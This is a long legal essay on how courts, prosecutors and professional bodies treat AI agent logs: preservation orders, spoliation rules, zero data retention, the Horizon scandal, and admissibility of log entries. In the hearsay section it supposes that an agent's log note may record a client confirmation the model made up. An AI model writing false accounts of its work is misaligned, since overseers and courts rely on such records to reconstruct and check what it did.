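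In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order wholesale preservation and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted, according to a news report, Law360's *OpenAI*. But her May 13 order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025), required the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

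OpenAI (2025) asked the judge the next day to reconsider, arguing that her order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses, schools and governments. She refused. At a hearing on May 27, she said that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

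The order at first seemed almost unlimited. LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025) listed temporary chats and responses sent through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the models, among the outputs covered. After the May hearing, OpenAI told customers that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with a zero data retention agreement. Whether deleting a chat removed it from OpenAI's servers therefore depended on the subscription. If an accountant deleted a chat from a Plus account in June 2025, OpenAI kept a copy, but it probably didn't keep one if a colleague did the same from an Enterprise account.

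OpenAI filed an objection with the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the publishers had no evidence to justify such a sweeping order. Stein upheld the order on June 26. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That inference is weak evidence, since people also delete chats about their health or their divorce. But he only had to decide whether OpenAI should keep the data for the time being, and a court can lift a preservation order later, while deletion is permanent.

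OpenAI's duty under the preservation order lasted about four and a half months. Both sides agreed to end it, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) did so in October, effective September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside and continue preserving data from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers named.

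### The order to produce 20 million conversations

Preserving a log doesn't give the other side a right to read it. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing names and other identifying details. OpenAI had itself proposed a sample of that size, but wanted to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI said 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case.

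The percentage did not settle whether the logs were relevant, because OpenAI was also relying on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Conversations that contain no copied articles can show what people normally use ChatGPT for, which bears on that defence. They are also needed to calculate how rare copying is, since the hits alone don't give a rate. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, explains that Wang found the logs relevant and the request proportionate. She thought the privacy concerns were reduced by anonymisation and a protective order, which limits who may see and use the material. Stein affirmed her decision in January 2026.

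Wang had earlier refused OpenAI's request for the Times's own AI logs. She found them irrelevant to the central issue and would have refused anyway because of the burden. The Times said it would need to review more than 80,000 entries, which the court estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. Nearly all of that cost would have been for lawyers to check for privileged material, not for storing or copying the logs.

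The florist would be asking for much less, only the trace of one run. The accountant's agent produced it in ordinary work, so it should contain little privileged material. But a de-identified copy would be useless to her, because she has to link the trace to her own return.

Unlike in the publishers' case, the provider is not a defendant in hers. Her lawyer could subpoena the provider, but it might cite the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that bars certain online services from disclosing the contents of communications to private litigants without consent. It isn't clear whether that law covers an AI service. Requesting the trace from the accountant would usually be easier. In a federal case, a party must produce relevant records in its "possession, custody, or control", and control generally includes records it has a legal right to obtain from someone else. If his account lets him download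 the trace, he can't refuse just because the file is on another company's server.

### How Rule 37(e) treats a missing log

The accountant may reply that the trace no longer exists. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs what a court can do about lost electronic records. A judge applying it works through these steps:

1. *Was there a duty to preserve the record?* The duty starts when a party should reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the record disappeared before that, the rule doesn't apply.
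2. *Did the party fail to take reasonable steps?* The advisory committee that drafted the rule wrote that courts shouldn't demand perfection, and that they should consider a party's resources and sophistication. A small practice can do less than a bank.
3. *Is the record really lost?* A deleted file is not lost in this sense if the party can restore it, or if further discovery can replace it with another copy.
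4. *Did the loss harm the other side?* If so, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". Examples are letting the parties tell the jury about the loss, or barring an argument that the record might have disproved.
5. *Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the record?* Only then may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party. Carelessness, even gross carelessness, isn't enough.

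If the agent prepared the florist's return on March 14 and the provider deletes every trace after 30 days, the provider would delete its trace of that work on April 13.

| What happened | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The florist first complains a year later | None, because nobody expected a lawsuit when the trace disappeared |
| She threatens to sue on April 2, and the accountant downloads the trace on April 5 | None, because a copy survives |
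| She threatens to sue on April 2, he does nothing, and the provider has a backup until May | The court can order him to get the backup, probably at his own expense |
| She threatens to sue on April 2, he does nothing, and no copy survives | Curative measures, if the loss harms her case |
| She threatens to sue on April 2, and he deletes the trace that evening | A presumption against him or even judgment for her, if the court finds that he meant to keep it from her |

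The first row is the florist's case from the original example. This rule allows a 30-day schedule even though tax errors often take a year to surface. Another law or contract may have required the accountant to keep the trace longer, but breaking a retention rule doesn't by itself prove that he expected this lawsuit.

In the fourth row, the harm depends on what the parties dispute. The return shows that someone entered the loan as sales, so she doesn't need the trace for that. But if the accountant claims that the loan agreement was never in the agent's folder, the trace could have settled that. A judge might then bar him from making the claim.

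A party who is threatened with a lawsuit and doesn't export the trace in the 11 days before the provider deletes it will struggle to show that he took reasonable steps to preserve it. The drafting committee recognised that a cloud service can fail for reasons a party can't control, but added that courts may ask whether the party knew of the risk and guarded against it. A party can foresee deletion under a published 30-day schedule, unlike an unexpected server failure.

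A court can find intent when a party leaves automatic deletion running for long enough. In 2023, a federal judge in California sanctioned Google in an antitrust case over its app store. Google's internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee turned on the history setting, and Google left that choice to each employee during the litigation. The judge found that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the case, and later told the jury it could infer that they were unfavourable to Google. The same conduct by the accountant would look less deliberate, because a three-person practice has far less experience of litigation than Google.

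The florist would probably sue in a state court, where Rule 37(e) doesn't apply. Some states are stricter. In New York, a judge can let a jury draw an unfavourable conclusion from the loss of a relevant record, even if the loss was merely negligent. The accountant would be safest exporting the trace as soon as the florist complains and asking the provider in writing to keep its own copy. If he plans to blame the provider, his letter may also put it under its own duty to preserve the records.

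### Airbnb v. Tillman and the files that never left the D: drive

The opposite problem arises when a party has promised to delete material but can't show that the provider deleted it. Alan Tillman is defending himself without a lawyer against a trademark claim by Airbnb in the federal court in Kansas. Airbnb gave him confidential marketing data, settlement agreements and an expert's report. Both sides had accepted a protective order requiring anyone who "intends to submit" such material to an AI tool to "first certify in writing" that they could delete it from the tool afterwards, that unauthorised people couldn't access it, and that the environment was secure.

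Tillman gave no such certificate. He kept the files in a folder on his own D: drive and allowed Codex, an OpenAI agent connected to his ChatGPT account, to read the folder while it did legal work for him. Robinson quotes his defence at a July deposition: "Nothing has been uploaded." Tillman later conceded that Codex had reviewed the expert's report.

On December 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access to the folder counted as submitting the files. She had told the parties in September that she couldn't read the word "submitting" any other way. Tillman proposed a narrower definition, under which a file would count as submitted only if an AI program intentionally selected, retrieved, indexed or reviewed it. Wieland found the change unnecessary and noted that his own conduct would have met the narrower definition.

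The result also makes technical sense. The harness of an agent like Codex can run on a user's computer while the model runs on the provider's servers. When the agent reads a local file, the harness sends the text to the model in a request, so the contents reach the provider's servers even though the file stays on the D: drive. A narrower ruling might have covered only the files that the agent opened, but Airbnb would then have needed a reliable trace to identify them.

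Tillman could promise to erase his folder and the outputs on his own machine, but he said he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Few customers could certify those systems. A court order can also require a provider to keep data it would normally delete on time, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and set deadlines between December 9 and December 31 for him to move the files where his AI tools could not access them. She also ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. She did not ban AI from the rest of the case or strike the documents he had drafted with it. Either side can still ask the district judge to review the ruling.

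The Wieland decision interprets one clause of one protective order, but professionals routinely receive other people's files under similar promises. The florist's accountant may have signed a confidentiality agreement with a client and then given his agent access to a folder of every client's papers. If a court read that agreement the same way, he would have disclosed all the papers as soon as he granted access. If the trace records everything the agent read, it also contains a second copy of the confidential files, and a promise to delete those files may also cover the trace.

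### What zero data retention leaves behind

Many firms try to avoid the deletion problem by buying zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them. The florist's ledger is still held in memory while the model works, but the provider discards both the ledger and the answer once the answer is complete.

Without a zero-retention agreement, a provider commonly keeps content temporarily to check for misuse. In 2025, OpenAI's standard retention period for API customers was up to 30 days. An accountant using a consumer chatbot usually can't prevent this retention by changing a setting, because providers normally offer zero retention by contract to approved business customers.

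Exceptions to zero retention vary by provider and service. They commonly include content that the provider must keep by law and, with some providers, content that its safety systems flag. Features that rely on storage also tend to be excluded. If an agent saves uploaded files on the provider's servers to resume a job the next day, the provider has to keep them until then. A firm can therefore have zero retention for its calls to the model while a memory feature in the same product keeps the florist's ledger for months. Zero retention also does not cover logs held by other companies, such as the mail service or the maker of the harness.

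Zero retention makes a promise like the one in Tillman's protective order much easier to keep, but it also removes a useful source of evidence. Dai and colleagues could check their ledger against the provider's copies only because the provider had kept some. Under zero retention, the accountant would have only his own record of what the agent received.

Rule 37(e) is hard to apply to zero retention because it covers lost records, and a record that never existed can't be lost. A firm that chose zero retention years before any dispute therefore probably faces no sanction under it. But if the firm switched the week after the florist's letter, a court could treat that much like turning on automatic deletion, since the firm would have stopped keeping evidence that it had kept until then. This is more likely if the agent was still working on her file.

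### The Justice Department's test for AI records

Federal prosecutors now have instructions to ask about that choice. On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on how they should evaluate compliance programmes, the internal systems that companies use to prevent and detect crime. The guidance applies to companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's current name for all AI, so it covers operators as well as providers (Department of Justice, 2026).

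*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes the memorandum's six principles, the fifth of which concerns records. The first is that using AI doesn't change the elements of an offence. Unexpected behaviour by a system isn't a crime by itself, but a company can't escape the criminal law by giving a task to an AI system. The second is that deficient controls don't by themselves prove the mental state that most offences require, and that misconduct alone doesn't prove a compliance programme was ineffective.

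Under the third principle, prosecutors apply the department's existing questions about whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Under the fourth, which concerns delegation, they should look at what the company permitted the AI to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. Blanche adds that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" don't establish effectiveness by themselves.

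Under the fifth principle, prosecutors should ask whether the records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did and how people dealt with it, including any instructions they gave, choices they made and warnings that came up. The sample questions include whether independent personnel could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began. Including warnings requires more than most agent logs record. If a junior emailed the accountant in February to say that the agent kept counting loans as sales, that email would belong in the account, but no agent trace would contain it.

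Zero data retention is one of Blanche's examples of a choice that prosecutors should question. They should consider whether it was reasonable for work of that risk, and whether the company kept other evidence. Robinson gives the example of an agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight. If the company has zero retention with its provider, the mail gateway would still hold the email, the ordering system would hold the order, and a grant might show the price range that someone had authorised. The information that the agent used to set the price could be missing. That could decide the case in a price-fixing investigation, but it may not matter if the investigation is about whether the supplier delivered.

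Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and doesn't require a particular recordkeeping procedure. That is legally accurate, but the guidance probably has more effect in practice, because prosecutors consider compliance programmes when they decide whether to charge a company. A company that can't explain what its agent did may find it harder to persuade them that it detected the problem early and dealt with it.

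The memorandum does not apply directly to the florist's claim. Her lawyer might quote it to suggest what records a careful firm keeps, and the accountant's lawyer would answer that it was written for criminal investigations of companies and disclaims any new duty. A federal prosecutor is unlikely to take an interest in a single misclassified loan, but might if the same error lowered the tax due in 300 returns, all approved within seconds.

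### The case for keeping less

Many firms have good reasons to keep fewer records. They must protect every extra copy of a client's file, and an accountant who wrongly discloses tax return information can face criminal penalties under US law. In the EU, data protection law also limits how long a firm can store personal data. Judges worry about extra copies too. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, another case in the Kansas court, the judge barred the parties from uploading any discovery documents to public AI tools. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* attributes the restriction to the tools' confidentiality and privacy risks.

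A longer retention period exposes more data in a break-in. If the practice prepares 400 tax returns a year at a steady pace and deletes full traces after 30 days, a thief who copies the archive gets data from about 33 returns. If it keeps the traces for seven years, the thief gets data from 2,800. Such a theft may be much more likely than a lawsuit in which the traces matter.

Storing logs costs very little. A model call of 25,000 tokens is about 100 kilobytes of text, so a run with 20 such calls produces about 2 megabytes. At one run per return, 400 returns a year would take about 800 megabytes. Reading the logs is expensive, as the estimate of over $1 million for the Times's logs shows. Deleting old traces on a regular schedule, before any dispute arises, is a lawful way to avoid that cost.

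These arguments are stronger against letting several companies hold full copies indefinitely than against keeping a single copy under the operator's control. The accountant could buy zero retention from the provider and have his own system save the ledger and the tool calls from each run, encrypt them, and delete them on a date set in advance. He would then have records to show the florist, and the provider would hold no copy that could leak.

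Moving the archive in-house could raise the risk of a breach, because a three-person practice may be worse at security than a large provider. He also wrote the record himself, so the florist has less reason to trust his copy than a matching one from the provider. Filing a daily checkpoint with an outside timestamping company would remove part of that doubt without revealing any client data.

If the agent runs entirely on the provider's servers, the accountant can save its logs only if the service has an export function. If the provider offers zero retention but no export, he would have only the finished return and the IRS acknowledgement, and neither shows whether the agent received the loan agreement.

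## Getting computer records admitted: the Post Office Horizon cases and US evidence rules

Suppose instead that the accountant kept the full trace and wants a court to rely on it. British courts relied on computer records in hundreds of cases against people who ran post office branches, but the system that produced them was much less reliable than the Post Office claimed.

The technology company Fujitsu supplied the Horizon system, which reached Post Office branches from 1999. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a count found less, the Post Office usually told the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, to repay the shortfall, and often treated it as proof of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office itself prosecuted. In 2010, a jury convicted Seema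 Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing £74,609, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

A shortfall is the gap between the figure on the screen and the cash in the drawer, so an error in the figure looks the same as a theft. In 2015, someone at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded an £8,000 cash transfer and pressed Enter again when the screen didn't clear. Horizon recorded it four times, so the branch appeared £24,000 short.

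Civil courts also accepted Horizon's figures. In 2007, the High Court found that the system was working properly and ordered Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer, to pay a shortfall of about £25,000. He also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000.

### The presumption that a computer was working

Until April 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it burdensome and not very useful. The courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the machine was reliable.

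This saves a lot of time when nobody has a real reason to doubt a machine. But it works only if the person disputing the record can find evidence of a fault, and a subpostmaster could see little beyond the branch's screens and printouts. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office initially resisted disclosing when subpostmasters sued. The florist would have a similar problem if the only evidence of a fault in the tax agent was in its provider's bug reports.

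Reform has been slow. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases, and suggested that any new rule should not cover ordinary digital evidence such as text messages and photographs. The consultation closed that April. It did not change the law, so a defendant still had to find some sign of a fault before the prosecution had to prove anything about the computer.

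### Who could write to a branch's account

Fujitsu also held audit data, a much more detailed record of activity at each branch's counter. The Post Office had to request it, and Fujitsu charged for requests beyond an annual allowance. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, it found no sign in many of the cases that the Post Office had obtained this data. It also found serious failures to disclose what the Post Office knew about Horizon's problems.

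Even when the data existed, an extract could omit the field that mattered. In October 2012, a customer was paying a £76.09 phone bill at the branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, when the connection failed. The records that Post Office staff normally used showed that the payment had been reversed under the subpostmaster's user ID, but he denied reversing it. Fujitsu explained that the system had generated the reversal while recovering from the failure. Helen Rose, the Post Office analyst who investigated, warned in 2013 that staff could misinterpret the same kind of data when giving evidence in prosecutions.

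In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. He was ruling in a civil case brought by about 550 claimants, most of them subpostmasters. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could change a branch's account remotely. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if it came from the branch's own counter. For part of the period, the logs of Fujitsu's most powerful user accounts recorded when someone logged in and out, but not what they changed.

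Fraser called the first version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, "not remotely robust". He found that its replacement was better but still had significant faults, and that a further version from 2017 was far more robust. He also found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. His judgment concerned the system in general, so it did not establish what had caused the shortfall at each branch. It still undermined prosecutions that had treated a shortfall as proof of theft without evidence of where the money went.

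Entries in a branch's account could therefore come from at least three sources: the people at the counter, the software and Fujitsu's staff. The subpostmaster's ID on an entry did not reliably show which of them had made it. An AI agent's record can have even more sources. The accountant, his junior, the agent and an engineer at the provider might all be able to change a draft return, perhaps through one shared login. Giving each a separate identity helps only if the log also records changes by the people who maintain the system. If the accountant says that he approved the return and an engineer then changed it, a log that omits engineers' changes is no evidence that the engineer did not.

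### One log entry under the US rules

The US Federal Rules of Evidence contain no general presumption that a computer was working. The party that offers a record has to show something about it first, though often not very much. Many states have similar rules, so the steps would be much the same if the florist sued in a state court. Suppose the accountant offers this entry from the trace, to show that he reviewed the return and that she had told him the deposit was sales:

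| Part of the entry | Content | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | March 14, 4:10:12 p.m. | The harness's clock |
| Action | Return submitted, with a hash of the file | The harness |
| Approval | "I have reviewed this return", 4:10:09 p.m. | A button that the accountant clicked |
| Note | "Client confirmed that the $30,000 deposit was sales" | The model |

He could authenticate the entry under Rule 901 by calling a witness who knows the system, or by using Rule 901(b)(9), which allows evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". To support the time and action recorded in the entry, someone would explain that the harness writes an entry whenever the filing tool runs, and might show that the entry matches the IRS's acknowledgement.

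"Accurate" here should refer to the recording, not the tax, because the harness can perfectly record the filing of a wrong return. Evidence about the harness's clock and filing tool also can't show whether the florist ever confirmed anything, so this method supports the top half of the entry much more than the note.

### How often courts use Rule 901(b)(9)

A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, found only 19 federal opinions that discussed authentication under the rule between January 1, 2020 and April 1, 2026. Of these, 12 were civil and 7 were criminal. The evidence was admissible, or potentially so, in 12 of the 19.

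The party offering the evidence had used Rule 901(b)(9) in only two cases. Usually the court mentioned it as a suitable method, or the opponent complained that nobody had followed it. Thirteen opinions also discussed the simpler route of calling a witness with knowledge. In one criminal case, a witness had used an Apple AirTag to track missing mail without knowing how the device worked inside, and the appeal court accepted her testimony as enough.

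The essay counts only written opinions on two legal databases, so it misses cases where a judge admitted a record without comment. Its findings still suggest that the accountant would do better to find a good witness than rely on this rule alone. Only one of the 19 cases involved AI, which had allegedly decrypted and organised messages, so the essay is little evidence of how judges will treat agent logs.

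The essay also found courts asking for more than proof of authenticity. The Ninth Circuit had earlier indicated that a party offering Google Earth images should establish the program's "reliability and accuracy", which requires much more than proving that the images came from Google Earth. Rule 901(b)(9) encourages this because it requires an accurate result. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, has proposed repealing it and leaving reliability to other rules. The essay concludes that the rule should perhaps stay for now, since some computer records might otherwise reach a jury with no check on their accuracy.

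### Certificates in place of a witness

Since 2017, a party has been able to use a written certificate from a qualified person instead of calling a technical witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. Under both rules, the party must give the other side reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

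A Rule 902(13) certificate for the filing entry would explain how the harness creates such entries and why the result is accurate. The accountant probably isn't qualified to sign it. An engineer at the provider might be, but would be certifying software that the accountant may later blame for the error. The certificate also has to be specific. According to the Texas essay, a Mississippi court refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

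A certificate under Rule 902(14) would usually show that the exported trace has the same hash as the original on the server. Matching hashes don't show that the original is accurate or complete. An exact copy of Horizon's data would have reproduced every false shortfall in it. According to the committee note on the 2017 amendment, the opposing party can still object that the certified information is unreliable.

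### Which parts of the entry are hearsay

The federal hearsay rule applies to statements by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed at a set of coordinates was not hearsay, because no person had made an assertion. The court added that a label somebody had typed onto the map would have been hearsay. By that reasoning, the time and the filing action in the accountant's entry are not hearsay.

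The approval is different because a person clicked the button. If the accountant offers the click only to show that he let the filing go ahead, it is an act, not a claim about the past. But the words "I have reviewed this return" are his own out-of-court statement, so he needs a hearsay exception to use them as proof that he had reviewed it.

The business-records exception, Rule 803(6), would probably cover the words if he clicked the button for every return. He can prove that routine through a witness or a certificate. The florist could then object that the record is untrustworthy, for example because the 18-page return had been on his screen for only nine seconds when he clicked.

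She wouldn't need this exception to use the same words against the accountant. Under the federal rules, a party's own statement isn't hearsay when the opponent offers it, so the hearsay rule mostly limits what he can prove with his own records. His typed instructions to the agent would be admissible against him for the same reason.

The model's note is harder to classify. If the florist did confirm that the deposit was sales, the accountant could offer her words against her. But the note is an account of what she said, and the model may have misread an email or made up the confirmation. If a human assistant had written the note, it would be a second layer of hearsay, and the accountant would need an exception for it. A model isn't a person, so the text of the hearsay rule doesn't clearly cover its note. The model's account could therefore face fewer hearsay objections than the assistant's,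 although there is usually less reason to trust it.

A judge could still exclude the note if its power to mislead the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a more general solution in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He would extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. In his example, a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no current evidence rule squarely prevents. Under his proposal, some AI statements could still be admitted through the exceptions to the hearsay rule.

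The federal committee that drafts evidence rules takes a different view. Its chair, Furman (2026), reasons in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts already admit some statements by people who never testify, when the circumstances suggest that the statements are reliable, so the objection is not conclusive. The hearsay exceptions would still need some rewriting to cover AI records. The business records exception depends on "someone with knowledge", and it isn't clear who that would be for a note that a model wrote.

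The accountant can prove the confirmation more easily by producing the florist's email. Nobody needs the note if the trace contains the email, and if he can't find the email, the note is weak evidence that there ever was one.

### A recorded action or an expert opinion

Rule 702 requires a party calling an expert witness to show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the court, is based on enough facts, and results from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. Since 2023, the federal committee has been considering what to do when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply roughly the same standards to the AI output.

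Most entries in an agent's log would fall outside the proposal, which covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it. A clerk who saw the return go to the IRS could testify to that without being an expert, so the proposal would not cover the harness's record of the same event. It would cover the agent's view that "the deposit was taxable income" if the accountant offered it as proof that he had filed correctly, because that is an opinion on tax. It would also cover a second AI system's report, based on the trace, that the word "sales" in the ledger had caused the error.

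In *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States*, one of the opinions in the Texas study, a New York federal court made a similar distinction. It suggested that a party would need an expert report to authenticate an algorithm's output, but not to authenticate the underlying data.

Some entries are hard to categorize. For example, a log might read "no loan agreement in folder". If the harness produced this by listing the file names, it is a record of a simple search. If the model opened 60 scanned documents and judged that none was a loan agreement, the entry's reliability depends on how well the model classifies documents. The accountant would need evidence of the model's error rate, or the 60 documents themselves, which a person could read in an afternoon.

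### Objections to Rule 707

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment on the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Comments closed in February 2026. The draft applied to "machine-generated evidence" and excluded only "simple scientific instruments". The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, complained that this wording would cover everything from household appliances to mobile phones. An ordinary agent log is also machine-generated, so a lawyer could at least have argued over whether it needed an expert.

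Other critics opposed the rule itself. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) praised the proposal's goals but thought its text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A few commenters wanted the committee to wait because they saw no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

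The redundancy objection seems weak. Rule 702 clearly applies to an expert who relies on AI, but it may not apply to someone who, in Furman's words, "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The case for waiting is stronger, because a rule written before courts have seen many examples may regulate the wrong ones.

In May 2026, the committee revised the draft but did not send it out for comment again. The new version replaces "machine-generated" with "a product of artificial intelligence". It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the output must also give notice. A draft note advises judges to consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An operator that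 kept no inputs would struggle to show that the system was reliable or that its output could be reproduced or audited.

The judicial body that supervises the committee also took no action on the rule in June. Any new version needs another round of public comment and, according to the Texas essay, could take effect no earlier than December 2029.

### The October meeting and forged logs

The committee had planned to ask outside experts in the fall about its AI drafts and whether it needed new rules at all. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026, and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. The meeting doesn't seem to have brought Rule 707 much closer to adoption. Law360's *Judiciary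 Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

A second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. It could apply to logs because its definition includes text. The opponent would first have to present evidence of fabrication, not just allege it. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. Furman reports that the committee saw little urgency, since only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge.

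Suppose the florist suspects the accountant had a chatbot write the trace after the florist complained. The florist's expert finds that the original file is missing and that the copy uses field names the harness adopted only in June, three months after the filing. These findings would probably trigger the higher standard. The accountant's own testimony would not ordinarily meet it, but a log fingerprint that a timestamping company received on March 14 very likely would.

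If he had typed the false entries himself, the draft rule wouldn't apply, and he would face only the usual low standard. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, defends limiting the rule to generative AI, arguing that other fakes are much easier to detect. That may be true of video, but it is much less convincing for logs, because anyone with a text editor and a genuine example to copy can forge a few lines of plain text.

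## Supervising delegated work: what lawyers and auditors must write down

Auditors must close a dated file soon after their work ends, which makes a false log harder to pass off. Lawyers must supervise the people and services they use, but they have few rules about what to write down when they do. Neither set of rules applies to the florist's accountant when he prepares her tax return. But both professions have long been responsible for work they delegate to other people, and both are now working out how that responsibility applies to work done by an AI agent.

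### What Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require

Nearly every US state has adopted some form of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 5.1 requires the lawyers who manage a firm to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them. Rule 5.3 extends these duties to the supervision of nonlawyers, such as paralegals, investigators and outside companies that store or sort documents.

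Under the Model Rules, a supervising lawyer is responsible for a paralegal's misconduct only if she ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. Discipline therefore depends largely on what she told the paralegal to do, what she checked and how she responded to warnings. The supervision rules don't require her to record any of this.

In 2012, the ABA changed the last word in the title of Rule 5.3 from "Assistants" to "Assistance", and the rule's comments covered services that depend on technology. Meyers and Adler (2026), in *Who supervises the system?*, argue that agents still fit the rules badly, because an agent has "no license to lose or judgment to train". This is a problem for discipline and training, but it matters less for records, since a firm can write down the instructions it gave and the checks it made, whether a paralegal or a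 program did the work.

### What the ABA and three state bars say about agents

The usual starting point is ABA Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, which applies the existing rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, managers should adopt clear policies on AI use, and supervisors should make sure people are trained. The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. She doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts herself, and found its summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't list any records she should keep of this test.

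In 2026, three state bars published texts that deal directly with AI agents: Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01, *Artificial Intelligence Use*; California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*; and Oregon's Formal Opinion 2026-208, *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications*.

| Text | Limits on the agent | Review before an action takes effect | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
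| ABA Opinion 512 | Firm policies on permitted uses of AI | Checking suited to the tool and the task | No list |
| Alabama | A written list of what the agent may do alone; no legal judgment, negotiation or strategy | A documented human checkpoint before any action | The tool, date, task, output and verification steps; regular audits of the agent's log |
| California | No legal decisions, legal advice or pleadings without meaningful supervision; limited access to the firm's systems | A lawyer's approval of every court filing; human review before client information leaves the firm | No list, but monitoring and access controls |
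| Oregon | The lawyer must be able to monitor and change a chatbot's responses | A lawyer's approval of autonomous actions is "prudent" | No list, but prompt review of conversations |

Alabama's text is the most useful for designing an audit trail, but its list of records omits the documents the agent received. What the agent received could be the most important fact in the florist's case. The list contains best practices under the existing rules, so a lawyer who skips an item probably does not break a rule by that alone.

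Alabama's checkpoint is more workable if read as letting a lawyer approve a class of harmless steps in advance, such as opening files in one folder, while requiring separate approval for each email or filing. If a person had to approve every tool call, as the literal reading requires, there would be little point in defining what the agent may do on its own, which Alabama also recommends.

California's guidance calls for more oversight as an agent gains autonomy. It warns that an agent with broad access to a firm's email and files could disclose one client's information in another client's matter. It also tells lawyers to reassess a system periodically, because updates can change how it behaves. A lawyer would find it hard to show she had done this without a record of which version she assessed.

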